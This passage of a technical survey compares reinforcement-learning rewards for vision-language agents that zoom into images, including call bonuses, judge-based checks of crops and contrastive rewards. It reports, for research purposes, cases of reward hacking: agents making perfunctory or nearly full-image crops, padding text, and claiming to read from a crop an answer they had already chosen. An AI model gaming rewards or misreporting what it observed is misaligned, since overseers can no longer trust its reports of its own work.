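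Ma and colleagues also tried a conditional bonus of 0.1. It made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool much more often, both on questions it could already answer and on questions it couldn't. The tool therefore corrected more wrong answers but also turned more right answers wrong, and the success rate of each call improved only modestly. Qwen3-VL, which had been trained to zoom before its release, behaved much the same with the bonus, without it, and after training without a tool. So a small bonus of this kind mainly changed how often a model without such earlier training zoomed, and did little to improve how well it zoomed or which questions it zoomed on.

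### DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV without their tools

Zhao and colleagues tested three released agents with and without the tool, using each model's official settings. In the runs without the tool, they still prompted the model to reason before it answered.

| | Benchmark | With tool | Without tool | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* | 81.8% | 83.8% | 100% |
| | HR-Bench 4K | 74.5% | 73.9% | 100% |
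| | HR-Bench 8K | 70.9% | 69.5% | 99.9% |
| Pixel Reasoner | V\* | 82.5% | 79.9% | 75.9% |
| | HR-Bench 4K | 72.9% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| | HR-Bench 8K | 65.4% | 66.5% | 41.4% |
| CodeV | V\* | 80.6% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| | HR-Bench 4K | 75.0% | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| | HR-Bench 8K | 69.4% | 68.2% | 94.2% |

The tool raised the score in six of the nine comparisons and lowered it in three. The largest gain was about 3 points, for CodeV on V\*, and the average was less than 1. DeepEyes zoomed on nearly every question and gained almost nothing. According to the paper's text, all three models call the tool on over 94% of questions, but the paper's own figures for Pixel Reasoner are much lower. The tool can't help much on questions where Pixel Reasoner doesn't call it, which probably explains part of the tool's small effect on HR-Bench.

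Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, report that DeepEyes scores 85.6% on V\* with the tool and 81.2% without it, a gain of 4.4 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a loss of 2.0. Wei, He and colleagues also report gains of 0.5 points on HR-Bench 4K and 2.7 on HR-Bench 8K. Their HR-Bench scores with the tool are identical to those in the original DeepEyes paper, so they may have copied those scores and run only the tool-free test themselves.

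That would matter, because the test set-up affects DeepEyes's score more than the tool does. With the tool, DeepEyes scores 90.1% on V\* in the original paper and 81.8% in the table above, and other teams report values in between. A tool effect of two or three points is visible only if one team tests the model with and without the tool in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated DeepEyes's training and tracked the model's accuracy without the tool. On V\*, this tool-free accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, although the model was zooming throughout training. The trained model scored 85.5% with the tool, which is 13.6 points above the untrained model's tool-free score, and it kept 11.4 of those points without zooming. On HR-Bench 4K, the trained model did better without the tool (73.5%) than with it (71.5%).

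### The text-only version of DeepEyes

In a related experiment in the original DeepEyes paper, Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions but had it reason only in text.

| | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Trained with text only | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
| DeepEyes | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

On V\*, training without crops produced 17.3 of DeepEyes's 18.9 points of improvement. The text-only model scored slightly higher than DeepEyes on HR-Bench 4K but almost 12 points lower on HR-Bench 8K. Zheng and colleagues conclude that zooming is essential for tasks that depend on fine detail.

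Zooming should matter more on the 8K version. An image of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels would take about 42,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, but DeepEyes's official test settings allow only 16,384. The software therefore has to shrink the width and height by almost 40%, and a crop can restore the lost detail. A 4K image needs fewer than 11,000 tokens, so it doesn't have to be shrunk.

But shrinking can't explain the whole gap. The text-only model scored 4.5 points below the untrained model even though both faced the same limit, so something in its training run seems to have hurt its performance on the largest images. When Zhao and colleagues took the tool away from the released DeepEyes, it still scored 69.5% on these questions. The tool's true benefit on HR-Bench 8K is probably closer to the 1 to 3 points found in tests of the finished model than to 12.

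### Which questions only the tool solves

An agent can get the same score with and without its tool but answer different questions correctly, so the tool might help it solve some problems while causing it to fail others. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that could be solved only with the tool. They tested two agents that write code, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, on 15 benchmarks of everyday scenes, text recognition, charts and mathematics.

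They compared each agent with the same agent under a prompt that forbade code, and with a text-only model. They trained the text-only model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a selection of DeepEyesV2's training questions, with example solutions that a larger model had rewritten to remove the tool calls.

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with its tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is asked what material a glove is made of. It writes code that only displays the original image again, then answers. The text-only model answers correctly straight away.

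The percentages may somewhat understate how useful the tools are. In the example of 100 questions above, the tool fixed 8 of the model's 40 failures, but the model would have solved 56 of the 64 questions it got right with the tool, or 88%, without it. Adding a second alternative model to the comparison would raise this overlap further.

Thyme's figure also reflects how seldom it used its tools, since taking a tool away can't change accuracy much if the model hardly uses it. On the everyday-scene benchmarks, Guo and colleagues found 255 Thyme rollouts with a tool call, compared with 2,195 for DeepEyesV2.

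Looking only at the questions where the agent called a tool is more informative. On everyday scenes, DeepEyesV2 was right with tools but wrong without them on 9.0% of these questions, and wrong with tools but right without them on 7.2%. For Thyme, the figures were 2.7% and 6.3%. Over all 15 benchmarks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out for both agents.

Guo and colleagues also had a second model pick out the rollouts in which the tool seemed to supply new, correct information that the agent then used. Even on the questions from these rollouts, DeepEyesV2 solved 60% without tools, and Thyme solved 79%.

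Some benchmarks had many more problems that only the tool-using agent solved. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, these problems made up 26% of DeepEyesV2's correct answers. But DeepEyesV2 scored 28.4% there with tools and 28.5% without, so it lost about as many correct answers with tools as it gained. Models often get a difficult question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so some of the problems solved only with tools were probably solved by luck.

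On TreeBench, a test of detailed reasoning about natural scenes, DeepEyesV2's accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.1% without tools, so this agent did depend on them. But the text-only model scored 42.2%, so a model trained differently could do just as well without tools.

### Learning from crops without zooming

Wei and colleagues took this idea further by using crops only to make training questions. Their model, ZwZ-7B (short for "zooming without zooming"), never crops an image when it answers.

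To make the questions, software crops small regions around objects from a large collection of images. A much larger model writes a question about a detail in one enlarged crop. Large models answer the question several times from the crop, and the researchers keep the question only if the answers largely agree. With the bakery photograph, the large models would get the enlarged sign and agree that it is green. ZwZ-7B would get the whole street photograph, with a box around the sign to show which one the question is about, and would be rewarded for answering "green". The boxes appear only in training. The final set had 74,000 questions.

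Wei and colleagues list these scores for ZwZ-7B and several zoom agents with the same base model:

| | Zooms to answer | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 78.5% | 71.6% | 67.9% |
| ZwZ-7B | No | 88.5% | 75.4% | 73.3% |
| DeepEyes | Yes | 85.6% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepEyesV2 | Yes | 81.8% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Mini-o3 | Yes | 88.2% | 77.5% | 73.3% |

ZwZ-7B matches the best of these agents on V\* and comes within half a point on HR-Bench 8K, but two of the agents beat it by about 2 points on HR-Bench 4K. The ZwZ models also answer around ten times as fast as the zoom agents, because they process each image only once.

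ZwZ-7B's score shows what a 7-billion-parameter model can reach without zooming. The comparison can't establish that Mini-o3's crops are useless, because the models learned from different questions and ZwZ-7B had help from much larger models. Mini-o3 can rely heavily on its crops, as the swap tests suggest it does, and still get the same score as a model that learned to read small details directly.

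Questions that developers collected to teach zooming are evidently also good training for a model that doesn't zoom. In another of the paper's experiments, Wei and colleagues used questions closer to those of the zoom agents, training Qwen3-VL-8B on DeepEyes's questions in the same way, without zooming. Its score rose from 78.9% to 84.8% on HR-Bench 4K and from 74.6% to 80.1% on HR-Bench 8K. Giving the model its official zoom tool without this training raised the scores less, to 82.3% and 78.0%. On V\*, the model scored higher with the tool (90.1%) than after the training (88.5%).

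### Where zooming still helps

Qwen3-VL is the best evidence that a zoom tool can add accuracy. Ma and colleagues measured these scores for Qwen3-VL-8B before they trained it further:

| | Without tool | With tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 82.7% | 90.1% | +7.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 74.4% | 79.5% | +5.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 71.0% | 72.4% | +1.4 |
| VisualProbe, easy | 41.8% | 56.7% | +14.9 |
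| VisualProbe, medium | 23.5% | 37.7% | +14.2 |
| VisualProbe, hard | 24.5% | 31.1% | +6.6 |

Wei and colleagues also found that the official tool raised this model's scores by between 3 and 4 points on V\* and on each version of HR-Bench. After the further training by Ma and colleagues, the benefit was smaller but still present. The confidence intervals of the two final scores, 67–72% without the tool and 72–77% with it, don't overlap.

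The largest gains were on the easy and medium splits of VisualProbe, where the model fails most questions without the tool. The tests of DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV above used only V\* and HR-Bench, where these models answer at least two-thirds of the questions without zooming. These models may gain more from zooming on harder searches. But a hard benchmark isn't enough to make the tool useful, since the untrained Qwen2.5-VL scored 39.0% on the easy split of VisualProbe without it and 21.3% with it.

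Qwen3-VL's gains also seem to come from what the crops show. Ma and colleagues collected the 187 questions that the trained model answered correctly after a tool call but wrongly without the tool. The human judges and Google's Gemini-3-Pro both rated the crop as helpful in 174 of them, or 93%, compared with 52 of 82, or 63%, for Qwen2.5-VL. A helpful crop doesn't prove that the model used it, but the same model got these questions wrong without the tool. Qwen3-VL's accuracy also fell sharply in the tests with random crops.

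The case for zooming on very large images is strong in principle. Wei and colleagues argue that training can replace most zooming, but they make an exception for images that the software has to shrink, because training cannot recover detail that never reaches the model. The measured gains are less consistent. The agent that Zhao and colleagues trained scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with its tool and 71.5% without it. Qwen3-VL gained less on the 8K version than on the 4K version in one team's tests, and the same amount on both in the other's. A tool can recover the lost detail only if the model crops the right place, which is harder to find in a larger image.

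A good crop can still raise accuracy substantially. Wei and colleagues built ZoomBench, a benchmark of 845 questions about small details, and tested models on the full image and then on a crop of the right region. Accuracy rose from 37.9% to 63.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 59.3% to 78.3% for Gemini-3-Flash. Even ZwZ-8B, which was trained to do without crops, rose from 58.1% to 73.4%. Part of the gain may come from the crop showing which object the question is about, which a zoom agent would have to work out for itself.

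## Rewarding crops that contain the evidence

On ZoomBench, cropping the right region raised accuracy by 15 to 25 points, yet neither the call bonus nor the conditional bonus depends on where the agent crops. Several teams have therefore added a grounding check to the reward, which tests whether a crop contains evidence for the question. The check either compares the crop with an annotated box or uses a second model to inspect it. Both kinds can teach an agent to crop the right place more often, but they do much less to make it read what the crop shows.

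### Overlap with an annotated box

*GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trains an agent to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. It scores each crop by its overlap with the correct box, the same measure Zheng and colleagues used to track DeepEyes's crops. The reward gives this overlap score a weight of 0.25 and a correct final answer a weight of 0.30.

This measure comes from object detection, where a box should fit its object tightly, but a good zoom usually includes some of the surroundings. In the running example, the crop of 120 by 90 pixels shows all of the bakery sign, which is 40 by 30 pixels, but their overlap is only 0.11. *SIEVES* (2026), which uses crops to estimate when a model's answer is reliable, instead measures how much of the object lies inside the crop. The same crop then scores 1, but so does the full photograph, which enlarges nothing. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026)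 keeps the overlap score but gives at least 0.4 to any crop that contains the centre of the target.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues chose a compromise for ToolsRL, the method they describe in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their formula penalises missing part of the target ten times as heavily as including extra background:

score = 2 × shared area / (2 × shared area + 0.1 × extra area + missed area)

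The three measures rank crops of the bakery sign very differently:

| Crop | Overlap | Share of the sign inside | ToolsRL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 by 90 pixels around the sign | 0.11 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Exactly the left half of the sign | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The whole photograph | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.003 |

Only the ToolsRL formula ranks the most useful crop first. When Dong and colleagues penalized extra and missed area equally, their model made 2.1 tool calls per question on VisualProbe and scored 42.9%. With the lighter penalty for extra area, it made 3.2 calls per question and scored 46.3%.

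All three measures need the target's location for every training question. Dong and colleagues used datasets that already had boxes, but they had to leave 4,000 questions about charts and scientific figures out of the tool training because those questions had no suitable annotations. It isn't clear where a box should go for some questions, such as whether a street looks busy or which of two lines on a chart rises faster, because the answer depends on a large part of the image.

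### Practising with the tool before answering

ToolsRL uses its box scores in a separate first stage of training. The model receives a sentence like the bakery question and has to find each thing the sentence mentions and report which of its crops shows it, rather than give an answer. Half of the tool reward depends on the best crop in the rollout, and the other half on the crop that the model names. In the second stage, the model answers ordinary questions with the tool available and is rewarded only for the answer and its format.

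Requiring the model to identify which crop shows the target, as well as make that crop, gives it some incentive to recognise the target in the crop. Most grounding checks don't provide this incentive. However, the model can still guess the right crop from the coordinates it chose.

The table compares this schedule with three others. The figures for V\* and HR-Bench are means of the scores on each benchmark's two question types, and the last column covers infographics that the researchers shrank to at most 512 by 512 pixels.

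| Reward | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | VisualProbe | Shrunken infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 91.3 | 75.1 | 41.9 | 60.2 |
| Answers and a conditional bonus | 86.3 | 70.9 | 44.1 | 62.5 |
| Answers and tool scores together | 89.9 | 70.6 | 41.4 | 55.7 |
| Tool scores first, answers second | 92.5 | 75.9 | 46.5 | 71.0 |

Combining the tool scores with the answer reward in one stage did worse than rewarding answers alone on all four tests. Dong and colleagues report that models trained this way often reverted to reasoning in text. Training tool use in a separate first stage worked better, but on V\* and HR-Bench it beat rewarding answers alone by only about a point. The gains were larger on VisualProbe and the shrunken infographics. Each stage lasted 200 steps, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

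### CodeV's judge

Hou and colleagues wanted a check that worked without boxes. In Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, the method they used to train CodeV, a second model looks at what each tool call returns:

reward = λ_acc × answer score + λ_tool × tool score

tool score = average of the judge's scores over all tool steps in the rollout

The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family as the agent. It receives the question and the crop, but not the agent's code or reasoning. Hou and colleagues first tried judging the code and reasoning, but found this unreliable and expensive. Because the judge doesn't receive them, the agent also can't raise its score by describing a bad crop persuasively.

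The prompt tells the judge to score a crop 1 if it clearly shows at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Obvious misuse of the tool, such as invalid coordinates or repeated crops that change nothing, gets a negative score. Since one object is enough, the judge doesn't penalise an agent for zooming in on one object at a time when a question is about two.

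If the agent crops the awning first and then the sign, its tool score is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625. If it crops only the sign, it scores 1. Averaging gives the agent some reason to try again after a miss, but adding crops after a good one can't increase its reward. If the judge's scores were added up instead, every extra crop would increase the reward.

Hou and colleagues kept the tool weight below the accuracy weight. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 1, and a rollout without a tool call has a tool score of zero. Five rollouts for the bakery question would then earn:

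| What the model does | Answer score | Tool score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zooms on the sign and reads "green" from the crop | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.45 |
| Guesses "green", zooms on the sign and ignores the crop | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.45 |
| Guesses "green" and zooms on the awning | 1 | 0.25 | 1.125 | +0.075 |
| Answers "green" without zooming | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Zooms on the awning and answers "blue" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.925 |

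With equal weights, a wrong answer after a perfect crop would earn as much as a right answer without a zoom. With a lower tool weight, any right answer earns more than any wrong one unless the agent has misused the tool. The judge distinguishes the crop of the sign from the crop of the awning, while a conditional bonus would reward both equally. But the 0.25 for a miss works like a small call bonus, because a useless crop still earns more than no crop. A model that ignores a good crop and guesses correctly also earns as much as one that reads the crop and answers correctly.

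For tasks that don't need a search, such as some counting and captioning problems, Hou and colleagues set the tool reward close to zero and keep only the penalties for misuse. Otherwise the model could increase its reward by making unnecessary calls. The exemption applies to whole kinds of task, so it doesn't prevent redundant zooms within search questions. If the bakery sign were 900 pixels wide, a crop of it would still get the full tool score.

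An agent could also satisfy the judge with a crop so large that it is bound to include the target. Hou and colleagues rely on the cold start to teach the agent to make small crops, and on the judge to give lower scores to crops in which the target is hard to see. These safeguards don't always work. In one rollout they give as an example of unfaithful tool use, the agent's first crop leaves out a recycling bin, and its second covers about 73% of the photograph.

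### What the judge added to accuracy

Hou and colleagues compared four rewards, all starting from the same cold-start model. The table gives average scores on their reasoning and perception benchmarks.

| Reward | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| Accuracy, plus a check that the answer follows from the reasoning | 50.4 | 67.6 |
| Tool-Aware Policy Optimization with GPT-5-nano as judge | 52.4 | 68.7 |
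| Tool-Aware Policy Optimization with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Training with the full reward raised scores by 3.0 points in reasoning and 2.2 in perception compared with rewarding accuracy alone. Checking the written reasoning made almost no difference. The choice of judge mattered about as much as having one, since using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge produced roughly half the gain or less.

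It is less clear that better crops caused the improvement. On V\*, where crops should matter most, the score rose from 82.7% to 84.8%, a gain of four questions. The largest gains were on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images (52.8 to 59.3), and on the mathematics problems of MathVision (27.3 to 33.6). Few of those questions depend on finding a tiny object. With GPT-5-nano as judge, the MathVision score fell to 23.7, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of these changes.

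The comparison also doesn't show how much the judge improved the crops themselves. Hou and colleagues audited the crops of the finished CodeV and of other teams' agents, but not those of the versions in this table. CodeV's good result in that audit may come partly from its cold start, which used 333,000 examples.

### Crops that answer the question on their own

A crop that shows the bakery sign may still be too blurry to reveal its colour. Liu and colleagues therefore used their stricter sufficiency test, in which a judge must answer from the crops alone, as a reward. During training, the judge is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is told to answer "I don't know" if it can't see enough.

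The easiest way to pass would be to crop the entire photograph. The reward discourages this by comparing the size of each rollout's crops, measured in tokens, with the average for the group:

extra reward = 0.5 × sufficiency × (mean crop size in the group / this rollout's crop size)

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the researchers cap the size ratio at 2. Suppose three rollouts make crops of 200, 400 and 600 tokens, so that the mean is 400:

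| Crop size | Size ratio | Extra reward if sufficient | Extra reward if insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 400 tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 600 tokens | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the 200-token crop cuts off the sign, it gets no reward and the 400-token crop does best. Each rollout is compared with the rest of its group, so cropping more tightly than the others always brings some reward, until the crops become too small to answer from.

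The extra reward doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, an agent that makes the sufficient 200-token crop but answers wrongly earns as much as one that answers correctly from an insufficient crop. Hou and colleagues prevented such ties by setting the tool weight lower.

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a cold start and then trained it for 80 steps on DeepEyes's questions, using four different rewards. Relevance and sufficiency in this table are the percentages of V\* rollouts with a crop that passed GPT-4o's checks.

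| Reward | Relevant | Sufficient | Total crop area, as a share of the image | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 20.0% | 28.8% | 15% | 1.4 |
| Pixel Reasoner's call bonus | 3.7% | 7.9% | 8% | 1.0 |
| Sufficiency without the size ratio | 25.7% | 58.1% | 199% | 2.0 |
| Sufficiency with the size ratio | 61.3% | 75.9% | 4% | 1.0 |

With the call bonus, the model made about one call per question, but the share of its crops that were enough to answer from fell to almost zero. This is strong evidence that a call bonus can teach perfunctory zooming, though the problem was less severe in the released Pixel Reasoner, which had a larger cold start. Its crops were sufficient in 41% of cases on the same test.

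Without the size ratio, the agent typically cropped almost the entire photograph twice. These crops technically passed the sufficiency test but defeated the purpose of zooming. Liu and colleagues also report that training became unstable. With the ratio, the agent settled on one small crop per question.

### Better crops, but little measured reliance

The trained model's crops were clearly better than those of the two agents Liu and colleagues compared it with. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on V\*, with the researchers' labels in brackets.

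| | Relevant | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner | 26.2% (37.2%) | 41.0% (43.7%) |
| DeepEyes | 50.0% (53.6%) | 59.4% (56.5%) |
| Liu and colleagues' model | 61.3% (69.6%) | 75.9% (71.7%) |

The human labels confirm the improvement, which matters because the model could have learned to score well with a particular kind of judge without making better crops. The improvement also held when Liu and colleagues trained on Pixel Reasoner's questions instead, with 75.1% of crops sufficient on V\*. The gains were less consistent on larger images. On HR-Bench 8K, 44.7% of crops were sufficient, compared with 34.0% for Pixel Reasoner and 25.8% for DeepEyes, but on HR-Bench 4K the crops were no more relevant than DeepEyes's.

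Better crops did not consistently improve accuracy. The model scored 91.1% on V\*, against 89.0% for DeepEyes and 85.9% for Pixel Reasoner. On HR-Bench 4K it scored 72.5%, almost four points below DeepEyes. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the quality of a model's crops and its accuracy.

When the researchers replaced the crops with wrong ones and kept the written reasoning, accuracy on V\* fell by 3.66 points, or seven questions, compared with 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel Reasoner. The published significance test implies that all seven answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right, so the effect is probably real. It is still much smaller than the 17.8-point drop when the researchers kept the crops and put a mistake in the text. On the two versions of HR-Bench, wrong crops lowered accuracy by only 0.6 and 1.7 points.

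The true effect may be larger, since the model could still rely on its own description of the original crop. But the result is weak evidence that rewarding sufficient crops made the answers depend heavily on those crops.

### Telling the agent whether its crop helped

In the methods described so far, the judge's verdict affects only the reward. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also adds the verdict to the agent's context. The agent crops by writing code. After each crop, the same model acts as a checker under a different prompt. It receives the question and the crop, but not the reasoning or code, and returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the crop is helpful, with a short reason.

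If the agent crops the awning, the checker might report that the crop shows a blue awning but no sign. The software then discards the crop and passes on only the verdict and the reason, so the agent can try another box or go back to the full photograph. If the crop is helpful, the agent receives both the crop and the verdict. The checker works the same way after training, without help from a larger model.

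The tool reward is the share of calls that ran successfully and returned something helpful:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

A rollout that crops the awning and then the sign gets a tool reward of 0.5. One that crops only the awning gets 0, whereas CodeV's judge would give it 0.25. The tool reward has a weight of 0.2, against 1 for a correct answer. Wang, Xing and colleagues tried tool weights from 0.1 to 0.8 and found that accuracy was highest at 0.2. Above that, accuracy fell, especially on reasoning questions, and the share of helpful crops barely improved. These results support keeping the tool weight well below the accuracy weight.

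The researchers tested the two uses of the verdict separately. They took correct rollouts that contained crops and had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judge whether any crop was helpful. For a fair comparison, they kept the crops the checker would have discarded. The last column is average accuracy on V\* and the two versions of HR-Bench.

| Use of the verdict | Helpful crops, V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Accuracy |
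|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% | 76.1% |
| Shown to the agent | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% | 78.1% |
| Used in the reward | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% | 77.8% |
| Both | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% | 79.4% |

The two uses of the verdict worked much better together. On HR-Bench 8K, each alone raised the share of helpful crops by 11 points or less, while the combination raised it by almost 49. A plausible reason is that the reward gives the agent an incentive to find a better crop, and the agent can tell from the verdict that it hasn't found one yet. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points.

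Wang, Xing and colleagues also tried giving the tool reward only when the final answer was right, as DeepEyes does. The share of failed tool calls jumped twice, to as much as 18%, and the agent then stopped using its tools. They explain that a conditional reward does not reward working code on questions the model can't answer.

The size of the reward probably matters too. Suppose direct answers are right 60% of the time and every crop is helpful. If the extra 0.2 depends on a right answer, answers after zooming must be right more than 50% of the time to earn a higher average reward. If the agent gets the 0.2 for any helpful crop, the threshold drops to 40%. The documented DeepEyes implementation has a much larger conditional bonus, 1.5 times the reward for a right answer, which would lower the threshold to 24%. This may be why a conditional bonus kept DeepEyes zooming but did not do so here.

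### Errors and costs of judging

A judge can reject a crop that contains the evidence. In the run by Liu and colleagues without the size ratio, the agent's crops covered nearly the whole photograph, yet GPT-4o found only 58.1% sufficient and 25.7% relevant. Some of these rejections are reasonable, because a sign that is illegible in the photograph is still illegible in a copy of it. But they also depend on what GPT-4o can make out. A sufficiency reward therefore favours crops in which the judge can make out the evidence, which may not be the crops that would help the agent most.

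FaithEyes has a different weakness, which comes from how Wang, Xing and colleagues trained its checker. They took example rollouts with one or two tool calls and labelled the last crop in each as helpful and any earlier one as unhelpful. A large model then wrote a reason to fit each label. They told it to criticise the framing if a crop labelled unhelpful did contain the target. The checker may therefore have learned to reject some useful crops, which the agent then loses entirely.

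The checker also shares its weights with the agent, so training the agent could make the checker more lenient. Results from the separate 235-billion-parameter judge suggest this wasn't a serious problem. When the researchers used that larger model as the checker during training, the share of helpful crops rose by only another 2 to 3 points, and accuracy hardly changed. But the larger model had also written the checker's example reasons, so it isn't a fully independent judge.

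Judging crops adds a lot of computation to training. With 256 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and 200 steps, CodeV's training produced about 410,000 rollouts, most of which probably had at least one crop for the 32-billion-parameter judge to inspect. Hou and colleagues list this added computation as a limitation. Liu and colleagues used a judge more than twice as large, but on only about 82,000 rollouts. Comparing boxes takes almost no computation once someone has drawn them.

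FaithEyes doesn't use a large model to judge crops, though it still uses a 72-billion-parameter model to check some answers and the consistency of the reasoning. Its reinforcement learning took about 1,360 GPU-hours, compared with 288 for CodeV on a faster type of GPU. The two runs differed in many other ways, so these totals don't show how much compute the judging used.

After training, the checker adds about 1,500 tokens per crop, but the agent saves more than that by making fewer calls and discarding bad crops. On HR-Bench 8K, FaithEyes used about 14,300 tokens per question, DeepEyes 16,500 and CodeV 31,100.

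### The right crop, misread

All these rewards score the crop before the agent writes anything about it, so only the reward for a correct answer depends on what the agent does next. In the five-rollout example above, the model that ignored its crop of the sign received the same reward as the one that read it.

CodeV's reward favoured crops that contained the target, but Zhao and colleagues later found that the model usually answered that the target was not visible in such crops. In some tests they had substituted other crops for CodeV's own, but when they left its first crops in place, it still gave that answer for 84.1% of those that contained the target. They conclude that supervising where a model crops may not solve the problem.

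That finding seemed to conflict with the report by Hou and colleagues that CodeV rarely made three or more calls. Measurements made for FaithEyes offer some independent evidence. CodeV averaged 1.3 calls per question on V\* but 3.2 on HR-Bench 4K. An agent that often rejects good crops would be expected to zoom repeatedly, but CodeV could also have been searching for targets it had missed.

Agents that locate items in screenshots have a similar problem. *AdaGround* (2026) examined 618 failures that remained after zooming and found the target inside the crop in 322 of them, or 52%. In those cases, the model received an enlarged view of the right button or icon but chose the wrong place. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* notes that its overlap score doesn't directly evaluate how the model interprets the returned image.

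A grounding check can still indirectly encourage the model to read its crops when the sign is illegible in the full photograph, because a good crop then helps it answer. But if the full photograph is enough to answer the question, the model can make a perfect crop, pass the check, and answer without using the crop.

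## Rewarding crops that change what the agent predicts

Unlike a grounding check, the text a model writes after a crop can show whether it used the crop. If the model reads "green" from a crop of the bakery sign, "green" should become less likely when the software swaps in a crop of the sky, but the swap should make little difference if the model had already settled on "green" before cropping. Researchers first used such swaps to audit finished models, and in 2026 several teams turned them into a training reward. The reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so it needs neither annotated boxes nor a second model to judge the crop.

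### The contrastive reward

*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way without a cold start. Each rollout can zoom once. When a rollout zooms and reaches the right answer, the software does the following:

1. It assumes that the model's crop was a good one and picks a second box elsewhere in the photograph.
2. It builds a second context, with the same reasoning before the call but with the second box's coordinates and crop.
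3. It takes the text that the model wrote after the real crop, including the answer, and computes how likely each token is in each context.
4. It combines these probabilities into a bonus.

token score = log(2 × p_real / (p_real + p_other))

bonus = 0.1 × tanh(sum of the token scores)

A token scores 0 if it is equally likely in both contexts, and at most 0.69 if only the real crop makes it likely. The tanh function maps the sum to a value between −1 and 1, so the bonus is at most 0.1, compared with 1 for a right answer. A rollout with a wrong answer gets no bonus.

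Suppose the model writes "The sign is green" after its crop, and only the probability of "green" depends on what the crop shows:

| Situation | p_real | p_other | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the colour from its crop | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.053 |
| The model had already settled on "green" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The model cropped the awning, and the second box happens to show the sign | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.022 |

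A conditional bonus would pay the same amount in all three cases.

The second crop takes little extra compute because the model only processes its existing text once more, without writing anything new. Training took 35.9 hours, compared with 34.5 hours for a run with Pixel Reasoner's call bonus. The contrastive bonus goes into the reward for the whole rollout, so training reinforces both the choice of box and the text after the crop.

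### Why the comparison has to get harder

For the first 30% of training, the second box doesn't overlap the real one. The overlap then rises steadily to 0.175. Two boxes of equal size with that overlap share about 30% of their area, so the second crop might contain part of the sign. The model then earns a large bonus only if its text depends on details that its own box shows and the overlapping second box doesn't.

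The reward was meant to detect reliance on the crop, but when the researchers used only non-overlapping boxes, the model learned to earn the bonus with perfunctory calls, without using the crop. In one example, the model had to name the colour of a backpack carried by a man in a yellow shirt. It wrote "black" before zooming, cropped a fifth of the image, and then repeated "black" as something it had observed in the enlarged picture. The researchers never saw this model change its first guess because of a crop.

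This is probably because a sentence about a man in a yellow shirt is unlikely after a crop that doesn't contain him, so it scores well even if the model chose the colour earlier. The model also raised its score by repeating words from its earlier reasoning and by writing more. With the harder boxes, it cropped less than 1% of the same image and correctly answered "blue".

Average accuracy on V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld was 72.0% with only non-overlapping boxes and 75.4% with the full curriculum. The final overlap needs careful tuning, since accuracy was 73.3% with a final overlap of 0.15 and 65.5% with 0.2.

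The formula also scores every word, not just the answer, and harder boxes don't fix this. For example, the model might guess "green", crop the awning, and write that the crop shows a blue awning next to a green sign. The words "blue awning" are much more likely after the real crop than after another one, so this irrelevant crop can earn a bonus.

The curriculum also teaches the model how to zoom but not when. The paper argues that a model should master a tool before learning when to use it, and leaves the second step to other work. The final model was tested on very large images that each showed a single muffin or chihuahua, so it had no need to zoom. It still called the tool on 99% of the questions, usually enlarging the number printed in the corner, and its accuracy was 72%.

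### Did it teach better zooming?

The researchers trained four versions of the model on the same 6,698 questions. They then trained each one further on questions from VisualProbe's training set, rewarding only correct answers. Besides the four usual benchmarks, they tested the models on grids of up to 256 small photographs of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. The models had to say which of the two was in a numbered cell.

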